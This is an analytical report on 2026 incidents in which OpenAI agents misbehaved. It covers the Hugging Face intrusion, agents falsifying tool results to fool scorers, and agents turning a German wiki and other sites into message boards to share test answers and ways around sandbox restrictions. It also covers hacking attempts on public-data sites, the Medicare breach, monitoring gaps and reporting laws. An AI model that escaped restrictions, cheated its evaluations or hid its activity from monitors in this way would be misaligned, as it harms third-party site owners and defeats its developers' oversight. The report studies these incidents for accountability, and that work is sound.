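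OpenAI's report is more reassuring about the manipulation of tool records than the investigators' findings justify. It says that none of the observed attempts affected the logs that its scorers or monitors ultimately receive. Yet OpenAI gave the investigators transcripts that contained false results. Both could be true if the monitors read a separate, better-protected record, but Wijk and colleagues guess that a scorer checking for cheating would have read transcripts like the ones they received. OpenAI could resolve this by specifying which record its monitors use and comparing it with the 96 altered transcripts.

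### AI analysts and OpenAI's conditions

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text a model processes), so the three investigators could not read most of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, did most of the analysis, using about $400,000 in computing credit from OpenAI. It produced more than a thousand pages, and the investigators checked what they could by hand.

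They caught some serious mistakes by the AI analysts. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. When an attacking agent proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-looking description, one analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the change.

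These weaknesses make the account of the agents' motives less reliable than the order of the main events. It is much easier to check whether a particular message appears in a transcript than to check a judgement about what hundreds of agents generally wanted. The investigators think their analysts may have made the agents look more benign, or better coordinated, than they were.

OpenAI also set limits on the inquiry. It chose the dates and could remove any information that was not already public. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI let them publish only thirty and had them paraphrase others. They say that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. METR took no payment apart from the computing credit.

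The investigators also worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They say this influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions. The greater risk is probably that the report understates some points, rather than that it gets important facts wrong.

METR had already published proposals, dated 28 July, for how outsiders could investigate an agent's misbehavior to learn what agents are inclined to do. Six of the seven questions in the OpenAI inquiry closely match those proposals: which models were involved, what instructions they had, what they did, why they did it, whether they worked together, and whether they concealed anything. OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the test itself had contributed.

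METR's proposals also included asking whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour and might correct it. The outside investigators did not examine these questions, which matter most for predicting the next incident. OpenAI's report gives some answers about training, but the investigators did not check them.

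Nobody outside OpenAI could test the main model under different conditions either. The company had cut off access to it and said that even its own researchers could not use it. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just attacked another company, but it left the investigators with only a record of what the model had done. OpenAI could instead allow limited tests in a sealed environment, with no connection to its other systems.

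### Would today's monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems". OpenAI does not say how it tested this claim, which activity would have triggered the alert or how many false alarms the system would have produced.

The claim is still plausible. Agents reached the open internet just after midnight on 8 July, more than three days before the first breach at Hugging Face. They also wrote openly about cheating and finding one another. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Even a fairly simple monitor could have noticed that something was wrong.

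But OpenAI built or improved much of this monitoring after studying the attack, and an incident is easier to detect when the designers already know what it looked like. A fair test would also have to include ordinary runs, because a monitor that raises thousands of alerts a day may flag the right agent without anyone reading the warning. Another reason for caution is that Anthropic's new monitors missed the Mythos 5 case when the model's reasoning misled them.

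Even a correct alert just over a day before the first breach at Hugging Face would have come too late for the Modal customer. Agents had taken over that customer's sandbox on the morning of 9 July, about 44 hours before the breach.

The larger doubt is whether people would have acted on an alert. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, OpenAI received an alert, correctly identified the test involved and let the run continue. Its new 30-minute rule for severe alerts is therefore at least as important as the new monitor. It is also developing a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds. In August OpenAI was still extending the monitoring to all work in which models can use tools, so its claim about one known attack does not show that the monitor would catch a similar one everywhere.

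OpenAI could test the claim by running the current monitor, unchanged, on a mix of ordinary transcripts and those from May, June and July, then publishing when the first useful alert came and how many false alarms preceded it. The May results would be especially informative because the agents were only beginning to use the message board and the warning signs were less obvious.

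## Traces that outsiders found on public websites

The METR and Redwood investigators relied on OpenAI for nearly everything they read. Other researchers had no access to the company's records, so they searched the open web for traces that agents might have left. In late August 2026, one group found that agents had turned an old German-language wiki into a message board, which OpenAI had not mentioned publicly. These agents had been assigned to look up statistics, whereas the ones that attacked Hugging Face had been taking a hacking test.

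### Finding the wiki and restoring its pages

The group was Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and three colleagues. According to *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026), they asked Kimi K3, a Chinese language model, which kinds of website might let a visitor change a page through a connection meant only for reading. Its answers included early wikis, and when asked for examples it named UseModWiki, a program from the early 2000s. The group used a script to probe each category further.

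Asking a model was a sensible way to start because language models learn from much the same text and may pick the same places. The search led to DSEWiki, a 25-year-old site for German-speaking programmers that had received about 20 edits in the past decade. The group published its findings on 4 September in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, which counted about 18,000 posts by agents, most of them on DSEWiki and the rest on related sites. The posts carried some 3,700 different names, according to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*. The number of agents could be higher or lower, since one agent can use several names and several agents can share one.

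A moderator had deleted many of the pages, but wiki software usually keeps earlier versions, so the researchers restored most of the deleted text from the edit history. A few deleted pages are permanently lost because DSEWiki saves only edits longer than 64 characters, and another wiki the agents used saves only those over 100. The host also publishes a log of visitors' network addresses, which was as important as the posts.

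The researchers put their data online with personal details removed, and Willison converted it into a searchable database. Anyone can therefore check the researchers' account against the posts, whereas nobody outside OpenAI can check the account of the Hugging Face attack against its transcripts. But the posts contain only what agents chose to write to one another, not their private reasoning or the results of their commands, so an agent's boast of getting past a restriction is a claim that may be wrong.

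### A message board for a timed test

The agents were working on timed research tasks, usually with five questions each. In one example, an agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question, then had to wait more than 43 minutes. It could research during the wait but did not know the later questions, which it would have very little time to answer. An agent that learned those questions from others could use the wait to prepare.

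The agents were supposed to read the web without writing to it. On 11 May, one tried to edit a public test wiki, and on 24 May the first agent post appeared on DSEWiki. For the next three weeks, agents mostly left lists of useful links. A moderator removed some of these as spam on 2 June. Activity jumped on 16 June, and agents made about 13,000 edits over the next week. They also began to address one another directly, ask for answers and pool results.

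On 19 June an agent noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order. It made a backup page with a name beginning "ZZZ", which the moderator would reach last. The next day an agent posted a way around one of the sandbox's network restrictions, and 14 minutes later another reported that it had worked. Editing stopped on 22 June, then resumed briefly on 1 and 2 July on a different topic.

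Agents also posed as moderators and tried to tamper with the wiki. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, called the tampering a hacking attempt in Seetharaman and Satter's Reuters article, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. OpenAI disputed that description. Either way, the agents had got round a limit on writing to the web, so this was a boundary breach as well as an out-of-scope action.

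Nothing on the wiki suggests that any agent kept running after its operator ended the run. Some agents did set up regular signals so that others could tell when one of them had been shut down, and some discussed how to preserve messages after a shutdown.

The wiki case adds most to the argument about training. Critics could attribute the Hugging Face attack to a test that asked for hacking. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, says the wiki case is definitive evidence that agents can misbehave even when the underlying task is harmless. The case does support this for cheating and getting round restrictions, but the agents did far less damage than at Hugging Face.

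### Were they OpenAI's agents?

The users seemed to be AI agents of some kind because they called themselves agents, edited faster than people can type, and concentrated on narrow technical questions like those in developers' tests. Working out whose agents they were took four more pieces of evidence, all circumstantial.

The account names are the weakest evidence of who the operator was. About half of them suggested a link with OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26". But anyone can choose such a name on a wiki, and models from other companies have at times described themselves as ChatGPT because they learned from text that ChatGPT wrote. Thousands of names following similar patterns make a lone prankster unlikely, but they don't identify the operator.

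The network addresses only slightly narrow down who ran the agents. ictbusiness.biz's *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports that about 98.5% of nearly 17,000 edits came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service. OpenAI sometimes uses Azure, but so do many other companies, including some that build agents. Eatransform's *数千規模のOpenAIエージェントが、古いドイツWikiに1.8万件の投稿* (2026) notes that another 197 posts came through Amazon's cloud, the hosting company DigitalOcean or Tor, a network that hides where a connection starts. Some agents' names appeared on more than one of these routes, which suggests that the same agents were changing routes, although a name is easy to copy.

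Visits from OpenAI are much stronger evidence. The first addresses connected with the company appeared in the wiki's log on 21 June, and 33 of them appeared on 26 June alone. That day accounts for 30% of all the visits that the researchers attribute to individuals at OpenAI. A sudden cluster of visits to a nearly abandoned wiki, more than two months before anyone outside had written about it, looks more like colleagues sharing a link than like the programs AI companies use to collect pages automatically or fetch them for customers.

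Even so, a visit doesn't show that the agents belonged to OpenAI. Its staff would also have had good reason to look if somebody else's agents had been signing themselves "OpenAIResearcher".

The sudden stop is harder to explain with an impostor theory. Agents had edited on 26 of the previous 30 days, and they stopped the day after the first visit. If the work had ended on a random day that month, the chance of it ending on the day of the visit or the day after would have been about one in 15. The moderator's deletions don't explain the stop well, because agents had been working around them for days.

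*Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) examines a second set of public records, from a service that opens links for its users and publishes reports of what it finds. Agents had been using the service to reach pages their own tools could not, and they looked for many of the same statistics as the agents on the wiki. This traffic collapsed on the same day as the wiki activity. The wiki's moderator could not have caused the drop on urlquery.net, which makes a cause local to the wiki even less likely. The change probably came from whoever was running the agents.

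OpenAI may have ended the runs because of what its staff saw on the wiki, or the runs may have reached their scheduled end. The 33 addresses don't help decide between these explanations, because they appeared four days after the editing had stopped.

Together, the four pieces of evidence make an impostor very unlikely, but they do less to rule out an OpenAI customer running the company's models on Azure. Such a customer's agents might have used the same names, and OpenAI could have stopped them by closing the account. The best evidence against this possibility was the content of the posts, which described timed tests and restrictions of a kind that a developer would set. No one could identify the model or the run from the traces without matching the posts to OpenAI's transcripts.

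### What OpenAI said

OpenAI itself eventually settled the question of who the operator was. On 4 September, a spokesperson told Reuters that the company could not respond meaningfully to a report it had not had the chance to review, and that the activity in Germany was unrelated to Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that incident. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known of the wiki for weeks. Four described resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers, to a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation.

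The next day OpenAI confirmed its role. Its agents had used wiki sites as makeshift message boards, according to *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026). The company said it was "past time" for standards on sharing such events and promised a framework within weeks, according to *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (Constantin, 2026). It called the episode a case of misalignment similar to others it had already disclosed. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the company did not say what it had known or when it had found out.

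The visitor log is good evidence that people at OpenAI had seen the wiki by 26 June, about two weeks before the first breach at Hugging Face. It can't show who they were, what they understood or whether they told anyone senior.

Whether the two cases were "unrelated" depends on what the word means. The Nightingale researchers, though critical of OpenAI, share its belief that different agents were involved. The agents on the wiki had permission to read the web, whereas those that attacked Hugging Face first had to break out of a sandbox.

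But the cases may share a cause. Both groups worked for the same company in the same months, and both responded to hard tests by setting up a message board and sharing ways around their restrictions. Mowshowitz also thinks the wiki explains the origin of a "zz" prefix. The moderator there was deleting pages alphabetically, which gave the prefix a clear purpose. If agents elsewhere used it without that reason, they might have picked it up in training, which would connect the two groups even if they never exchanged a message. Testing this would require OpenAI's training records.

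Von Arx doubts that the Hugging Face attack would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki activity. Publicity might have prevented the attack by forcing a wider review in June. But OpenAI's staff had more direct warnings about the agents that later attacked Hugging Face, and they let those runs continue.

Later in September, OpenAI named this sort of behaviour "agent spam", meaning that its models post on other people's sites. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) summarises the company's statement, made while it was notifying affected sites. On 25 September OpenAI added that agents in its research environment had sent out training and evaluation data while using outside services. This fits the researchers' earlier finding that agents had posted test questions and answers on the wiki. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party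 impact from misaligned models* still describes the Hugging Face intrusion as the most severe activity of its kind that the company has identified. Its summaries of the other cases are anonymous, so outsiders cannot easily match them to the sites they have found.

### More sites within days

Within hours of the report's publication, the German AI researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller had fed its data to an AI agent and told it to look for the same odd names and repeated phrases elsewhere, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Wiedermann-Möller belongs to Swarmchasers, a group of volunteers who share their finds on the chat service Discord. By 10 September, the group said it had found probable agent activity on at least 14 websites. Most of these finds were a handful of posts. Many had not been independently confirmed, and the volunteers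 could not connect most of the sites to any company.

Other counts from the same week are similar. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Used At Least 10 More Sites For Unauthorized Communications* (2026) quotes a Reuters report that cites six sets of investigators. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites*, put the number of sites at 12 or more. These lists probably overlap, so adding them would exaggerate the total.

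One of the sites was a wiki that a high school teacher had built for chemistry classes. Agents edited it almost 30 times between May and July, leaving links to help one another. On simple text-sharing sites, they exchanged more than 100 messages about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa.

In a more serious case, the researcher Kenneth DeGraff found that agents had searched the web for access keys that people had left exposed, then used them to get data from an FBI crime statistics website. The data was public and the keys are easy to obtain, so the researchers describe this as getting round a barrier against bots rather than hacking a private database, but the agents were still using other people's credentials. DeGraff also linked some of the activity to Vanderbilt University, where agents requested one news address tens of thousands of times. Their requests, including one person's access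 key, ended up on a statistics page that anyone could read.

Matching names and phrases is a reasonable way to link sites, provided the posts date from before 4 September. After that day the whole collection was public, and a prankster, or an agent that had read about the case, could have imitated it. Imitation isn't much of a concern for the chemistry wiki, because the edits were months old. A new post in the same style would need better evidence to link it to the others.

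Cable and colleagues extended the record back to November 2025, releasing some 30,000 scans from then to September 2026 that may have come from agents. The evidence is fairly good from 6 March 2026, when something that behaved like an agent tried one method after another to get Thai drug-enforcement statistics. For November, they have only bursts of simpler requests and are less confident that the same agents were involved. They suggest that agents may have learned the behaviour over several training runs. The data is consistent with this but does not prove it.

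The scans also show three attempts in May and June to hack providers of public data: the University of New Mexico's digital library, the statistics site Data USA and an Australian government health institute. In each case the agents had an ordinary research task and turned to hacking after other methods had failed. None seems to have succeeded. Shared targets, methods and timing connect the last two attempts to the agents on the wiki, so their link to OpenAI is fairly strong, while the New Mexico attempt's link is weaker.

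### Agents that leave no public trace

In each of these cases, the agents wrote on a page that anyone could read or used a service that publishes its records. Most websites keep their logs private, so an agent that logs in with a stolen password, copies a file and leaves will normally appear only in the records of the site and of its own operator.

Traces on public websites are a poor sample of what agents do, because outsiders can't see what agents do elsewhere. Suppose 1,000 of a tour company's agents overstep their limits: 900 read pages they should have left alone, 80 get into other people's accounts, and 20 post on a public wiki. Outside researchers can find at most the 20 that posted. If they treated those as typical, they would conclude that agents overstep by posting on wikis, and would miss the 80 that got into accounts and did the most harm.

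The same problem distorts comparisons between companies. If one developer's agents left hundreds of silly messages on public pages while another's quietly broke into a few private databases, a count of public traces would make the second developer look better. OpenAI may be prominent in these searches partly because of how its agents behaved, and partly because they were easy to recognise after putting the company's name in thousands of signatures.

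The search methods narrow the sample further. Kimi K3 suggested where to look first, so the researchers were most likely to find agents that had chosen the same places. Volunteers then searched for phrases from the first find, which was more likely to turn up more of the same agents than different ones. An agent that worked alone would have had no reason to post messages, and posts left no trace if a site's owner deleted them as spam and kept no history.

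Unlike outsiders, Wikipedia's parent organisation, the Wikimedia Foundation, could search its own systems. It announced its findings on 5 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026). The foundation believes that OpenAI's agents edited its wikis without permission and tried unsuccessfully to hack a note-taking tool that it hosts. Heavy traffic from the agents may also have helped cause a partial outage in May. The foundation found no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data. The edits were on pages that general readers do not see, so they attracted little attention for months, even though they were public and on some of the most closely watched sites on the web. A patient outsider could have found the edits, but would have had trouble linking the outage to the agents' traffic.

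Public records can also be incomplete for places where agents are known to have been. Cable and colleagues could not rule out successful attacks that went through private scans or other services. Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) likewise concluded in *Rogue Agents Investigation*, a 48-hour study by the firm Asymmetric Security, that public information alone cannot rule out access to sensitive data, because records are missing.

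The number of known sites is therefore a minimum, and the mixture of behaviour on them may be quite different from the mixture overall.

### Wrong dates in incident databases

People who want an overall picture often turn to incident databases, which collect reports of harm or misbehaviour by AI systems. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs one of the best known and builds it largely from news coverage. Some of its entries date the wiki case to 2023 and 2024, although the agents made their edits between May and July 2026.

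An error like this could mislead anyone who counts incidents by year. It makes the behaviour look two or three years older than it is, and separate entries can make one case look like several. A reader asking whether training had recently made agents more inclined to collude might take these entries as evidence that agents had always colluded. The mistake is easy to correct here because the wiki's edit history gives the time of each surviving post. A wrong date may be much harder to notice for incidents without a public record.

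News reports contain errors that can end up in a database built from them. Nolan's article on the additional websites dates the Hugging Face attack to August, while Smalley's *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (2026) dates it to June. Hugging Face's own reconstruction runs from 9 to 13 July. An automated system that relied on these dates could easily record three separate attacks.

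Descriptions of the findings can also change from one account to another. Smalley's article, citing Asymmetric's initial findings, lists the Mayo Clinic and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention among 55 websites from which agents "accessed data". The firm's fuller account describes evidence that agents had *probed* those two organisations' sites, which may mean only that they requested a page that doesn't exist. Smalley did note that most of the data was public and that no outside experts had confirmed the findings. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it was investigating, and that much of the activity involved routine research using public information. A one-line database entry could include the number 55 but would probably omit all of these qualifications.

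Even if a database's dates are accurate, its totals depend on what counts as one incident. The wiki case could be one incident, because one company's agents were doing one kind of task. It could also be a dozen or more, one for each site, or about 18,000, one for each unauthorised post. Anyone comparing 2026 with an earlier year needs to know which definition the database used and whether it was the same in both years.

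## The Australian case and the duty to disclose incidents

The researchers who searched public websites could not see private server logs, which would settle most of what is still disputed about an OpenAI agent's visit to an Australian government site. On 18 June 2026, the agent was researching medical spending when it got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public site that produces reports on Australia's national health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, did not know about it until OpenAI sent an email 84 days later.

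### Two accounts and a challenge

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public on 24 September. He said the site repeatedly blocked the agent's requests, but the agent got around the blocks and gained unauthorised access to non-public files. He said it had accessed internal file names and written files to an internal server. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes him as saying that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage".

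OpenAI at first said publicly only that its models "took actions we did not intend". Its email to Services Australia, which ministers later released, had been more specific. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes the main passages. In the email, OpenAI said the model had found how to make the server follow instructions submitted through the public reporting interface, without an account or password. The model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had reached patient records or login details, deleted anything or kept a way back in. In its public apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI accepted that its models had accessed Australian government sites in ways "they were not authorised to".

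By the end of September, the company and the government agreed that the access was unauthorised. The main challenge to that view came from *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026), an article in the cybersecurity publication The Record. Archived copies of the site showed that it had needed no login for over a decade. An upgrade in March 2025 added a login page, but also a guest entrance that signed in any visitor automatically. The site's own code sent people who wanted Medicare statistics to that entrance.

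The archive also contained possible ordinary explanations for other parts of the government's account. The site's code listed internal folders and files where anyone could read them. Since at least 2018, the site had saved a chart image in a temporary folder whenever a visitor asked for a chart, which might explain the files on the server. A former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told Martin it was unclear whether the visit was a hack "in the normal sense of the term". Neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs.

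This was a strong challenge on 25 September, when neither side had publicly described the technique, but OpenAI's email weakens it considerably. Public access explains how the agent reached the reporting interface without a password, but not how it made the server follow the agent's own instructions. A ferry company may let anyone use its timetable page and still not expect visitors to read its server's settings through it. A chart image is also a poor match for a test file that the agent created and then read back. And the archived code dates from April 2025, more than a year before the visit, so the site may have changed by then.

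The email is only OpenAI's summary of its own records, but a company has little reason to invent a break-in by its own model. The government's claim about repeated refusals has less support. According to Information Age, the agent had just tried and failed to get non-public data from another body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, so some or all of the refusals may have happened there.

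### What officials have established since

The most useful official finding is that the site had a vulnerability. Services Australia's security staff confirmed this on 15 September, before the public knew about the incident, with help from people who test systems by attacking them. The public learned of the finding only after the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament on 23 November. It shows that a visitor could have misused the server, not that the agent did. But together with OpenAI's email, it makes an intrusion much more likely than a misunderstanding about an open page.

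Officials have also narrowed the list of affected sites from the four mentioned in early reports. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026), acting prime minister Richard Marles said on 24 September that only the Medicare site had been accessed without authorisation. He said agents had made normal use of public information at the health institute, Victoria's health department and the New South Wales crime statistics bureau.

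OpenAI's account differs slightly. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the company disclosed the incidents at the Victorian and New South Wales sites but left out the health institute because the activity there "seemed consistent with public access". Yet Cable and colleagues had found public records of agents trying to hack the institute in May or June. An agent whose attack fails obtains only public data, so a review that looked only at what agents obtained could miss the attempt.

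The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led a broader review of how the government had handled the case. On 10 November the government released the review's 18 recommendations but not its findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The full document, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, finds that both the timing and the method of OpenAI's first notice were inadequate. It says the case mattered less for its "immediate cyber impacts" than for what it revealed about how prepared Australia was.

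A separate forensic investigation is better placed to establish what the agent did. It has help from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency. Albanese said in November that there was a "clear indication" that the agent had not obtained anyone's personal details. That agrees with OpenAI's review, but the material tabled in parliament is correspondence, which cannot replace the server's records.

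### The log entries that would decide it

Both sides should have had records of the visit, and each side's records would test the other's account.

| Question | Services Australia's records | OpenAI's records |
|---|---|---|
| Did the site refuse the agent before it got in? | Refused requests from the agent's address, followed by one that succeeded | The refusal messages the agent received and its reasoning about them |
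| Did the agent come in as an ordinary guest? | The site's settings on 18 June, including what guests could do | The address it requested and how it found that address |
| Did it make the server follow its own instructions? | A job in the reporting software's log that matches none of the standard reports | The full text of the request |
| Which files did it read? | File-access entries and the size of each reply | The contents that came back |
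| What did it write? | The name, type and creation time of each new file | The requests that created the file and read it back |
| Did it return or leave anything behind? | Later requests from related addresses, new accounts and scheduled jobs | Gateway logs for every run that could have reached the site |

If the logs showed an ordinary guest session, standard reports and nothing written except chart images, Martin's explanation would be right and OpenAI's email wrong. A job that matched no standard report would support the email. The logs could also show that each account is partly right, if an agent got in through access the site had left open and then did things no guest should have been able to do.

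The server's records may not be enough to settle this. Many web servers record the address of a page but not the text a visitor submits, so OpenAI's transcript may hold the only full copy of the agent's instructions. The site's records are better evidence of what changed on the server, because a script can create a file without printing anything in the transcript. Investigators would also need to allow for time zones, because the visit took place between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in Canberra, when it was still 18 June in San Francisco.

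Services Australia may have changed some of the evidence while protecting the site. Its staff were already strengthening security on 14 September, the day before they confirmed the vulnerability. Closing the hole quickly was sensible, but unless they first copied the old settings and temporary files, it may now be hard to tell what a guest could do in June.

### Where the 84 days went

OpenAI found the intrusion on about 11 August, 54 days after the visit, during the review of past runs that it began after the Hugging Face attack. It emailed Services Australia 30 days after finding the intrusion. The company says it wanted to finish investigating and give a detailed account first, and now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

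OpenAI had sent the email to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day, and nobody read it for almost 36 hours. The news reached the prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator nine days after the email was sent. OpenAI had offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but Services Australia did not ask for details until 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026).

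A reporting deadline could have shortened only the part of this delay that came after OpenAI discovered the incident. If OpenAI had been required to notify the agency within 72 hours of discovery, the email would have been due on 14 August, 27 days before it arrived. Only better monitoring or an earlier search would have shortened the 54 days before discovery.

Even so, evidence could be lost in those 27 days. If the site kept its server logs for 60 days, the entries for 18 June would have disappeared on 17 August. Staff notified on 14 August would have had three days to save them. By 10 September, the agency would have had to rely on OpenAI's records.

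### Notices to more than 100 organisations

Australia was one of many recipients of OpenAI's warnings. By 26 September, the company had notified more than 100 organisations of what it calls misaligned agent activity, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). The activity included getting round access restrictions, using exposed login details, sending commands to websites and turning public pages into message boards, as happened on the German wiki.

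Not every notice means there was a break-in, because OpenAI also notifies an organisation when it cannot tell whether the information an agent reached was meant to be public. This is often hard to judge from outside. The Medicare site's code, for example, let visitors in without a login. A site's owner can usually find out in minutes by checking what the site was supposed to publish.

The number is not a full count of affected organisations either. The review covers about 50 petabytes of records, uses roughly 7,000 specialised processors and costs more than $500,000 a day. AI systems pick out possible cases, which people then examine. OpenAI told Martin that it was starting with the most serious incidents and expected the work to take months.

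Each notice also lets the recipient check OpenAI's review. If an organisation's logs show the listed visits and others that the notice left out, the review missed some. If recipients pooled their results, even anonymously, outsiders could estimate how much the review misses, which they cannot do from OpenAI's own total.

Some of the affected sites belong to the US government. Associated Press' *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026) reports OpenAI saying that its agents had interacted with several of them in "unexpected ways". According to Smalley and Greig, these included trying and failing to break into the Department of Education's website, and copying data from the Securities and Exchange Commission without permission from the people training the agents. The commission's data was already public, so it probably lost nothing. The attempt on the Department of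 Education was more serious, even though it failed, because the agents were trying to get past another organisation's defences.

### Reporting laws and the incidents they leave out

OpenAI largely decided for itself when to send these notices and what to put in them. Fischer and Presta (2026) explain in *AI Goes Off Script* that no US federal law clearly requires a developer to report such incidents. They add that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that Gemini had hacked three companies, and did so only when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

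Several laws do require reports of some AI incidents. The table shows their deadlines and whether they apply to models that a company is still training or testing, as in most of the 2026 cases.

| Rule | Deadline | Agents in training or testing |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Covered, but only for a narrow set of incidents |
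| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, from the start of 2027 | 72 hours | Probably the same, because the definition is essentially the same |
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" | Disputed for models not yet on the market |
| EU code of practice, which companies choose to sign | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Covered, if the incident counts as serious |

SB 53 can apply before a model is on sale, because it covers developers that have begun training a sufficiently large model, and its definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from development. The difficulty is its definition of a "critical safety incident", because three of the four kinds require an actual death, injury or catastrophe. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.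 A catastrophe here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident.

The Medicare case falls far short of this definition. It caused no known injury, and nothing published suggests that the agent tried to deceive OpenAI. The Hugging Face attack comes closer, because some agents falsified results in their transcripts. But they were trying to fool a scorer, and lawyers could argue about whether a scorer is a form of monitoring and whether crude tests of the technique showed a higher risk of catastrophe. Fischer and Presta conclude that no incident so far has clearly met the definition. New York and Illinois will require faster reports, but this won't affect incidents that the definition excludes.

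Even a report under SB 53 might not have helped Services Australia. It would have gone to California's Office of Emergency Services, which the law doesn't require to pass it on to the owner of an affected website. The public would see only anonymised information in an annual summary. These reports are meant to help a government notice dangerous trends, but a site owner needs to know which server and date to check.

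The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the EU's AI Office. Under the Act, an incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argues that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta say the definition arguably excludes the attack. The European Commission says serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding.

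The uncertainty has already affected what companies report. OpenAI filed no formal report on another security incident, known as "RubyGems", according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026). The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Without a clear threshold, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI broke the rule or correctly decided that it did not apply.

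The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in "real-world conditions". A developer could argue that a sealed hacking exercise was ordinary testing even if an agent got out. A regulator could reply that conditions became real when the agent reached somebody else's server. The regulator's reading fits the purpose of the reporting duty better, since the server's owner suffers the same harm whether or not the model is on sale. But the exemption was written for deliberate tests, so it is unclear whether it still applies when a test connects to the internet by accident.

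This argument is harder to make under the code of practice, which sets out how companies can comply with the Act. The code asks signatories to track and report serious incidents throughout a model's life, including development before release. It requires them to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved, send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and keep the relevant documentation for at least five years. The documentation requirement may matter most for reconstructing an agent's actions, but it covers only what the company gathered about an incident it had recognised. The company can still delete a transcript that nobody has flagged on its normal schedule.

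These deadlines all depend on the company discovering the incident. A developer that searches its old runs may have to report dozens of incidents that it could have avoided reporting by not looking. To address this problem, Australia's review recommends that the government explore protections for companies that promptly report incidents and near misses. Such protections could make companies more willing to search, but they would also limit how a regulator could use what companies report.

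### Who can demand the records

Developers choose what to include in an incident report, but an investigator can ask for the underlying transcripts and logs. The AI Office has had enforcement powers since August. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the office had sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the office had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. Its requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

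The office was still assessing the replies on 6 December, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. It had not yet opened an investigation, although some accounts, including Fischer and Presta's, describe this as one. Formal proceedings could begin that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of a company's annual sales. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, notes that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, so the companies may challenge the office's authority before it obtains everything it wants.

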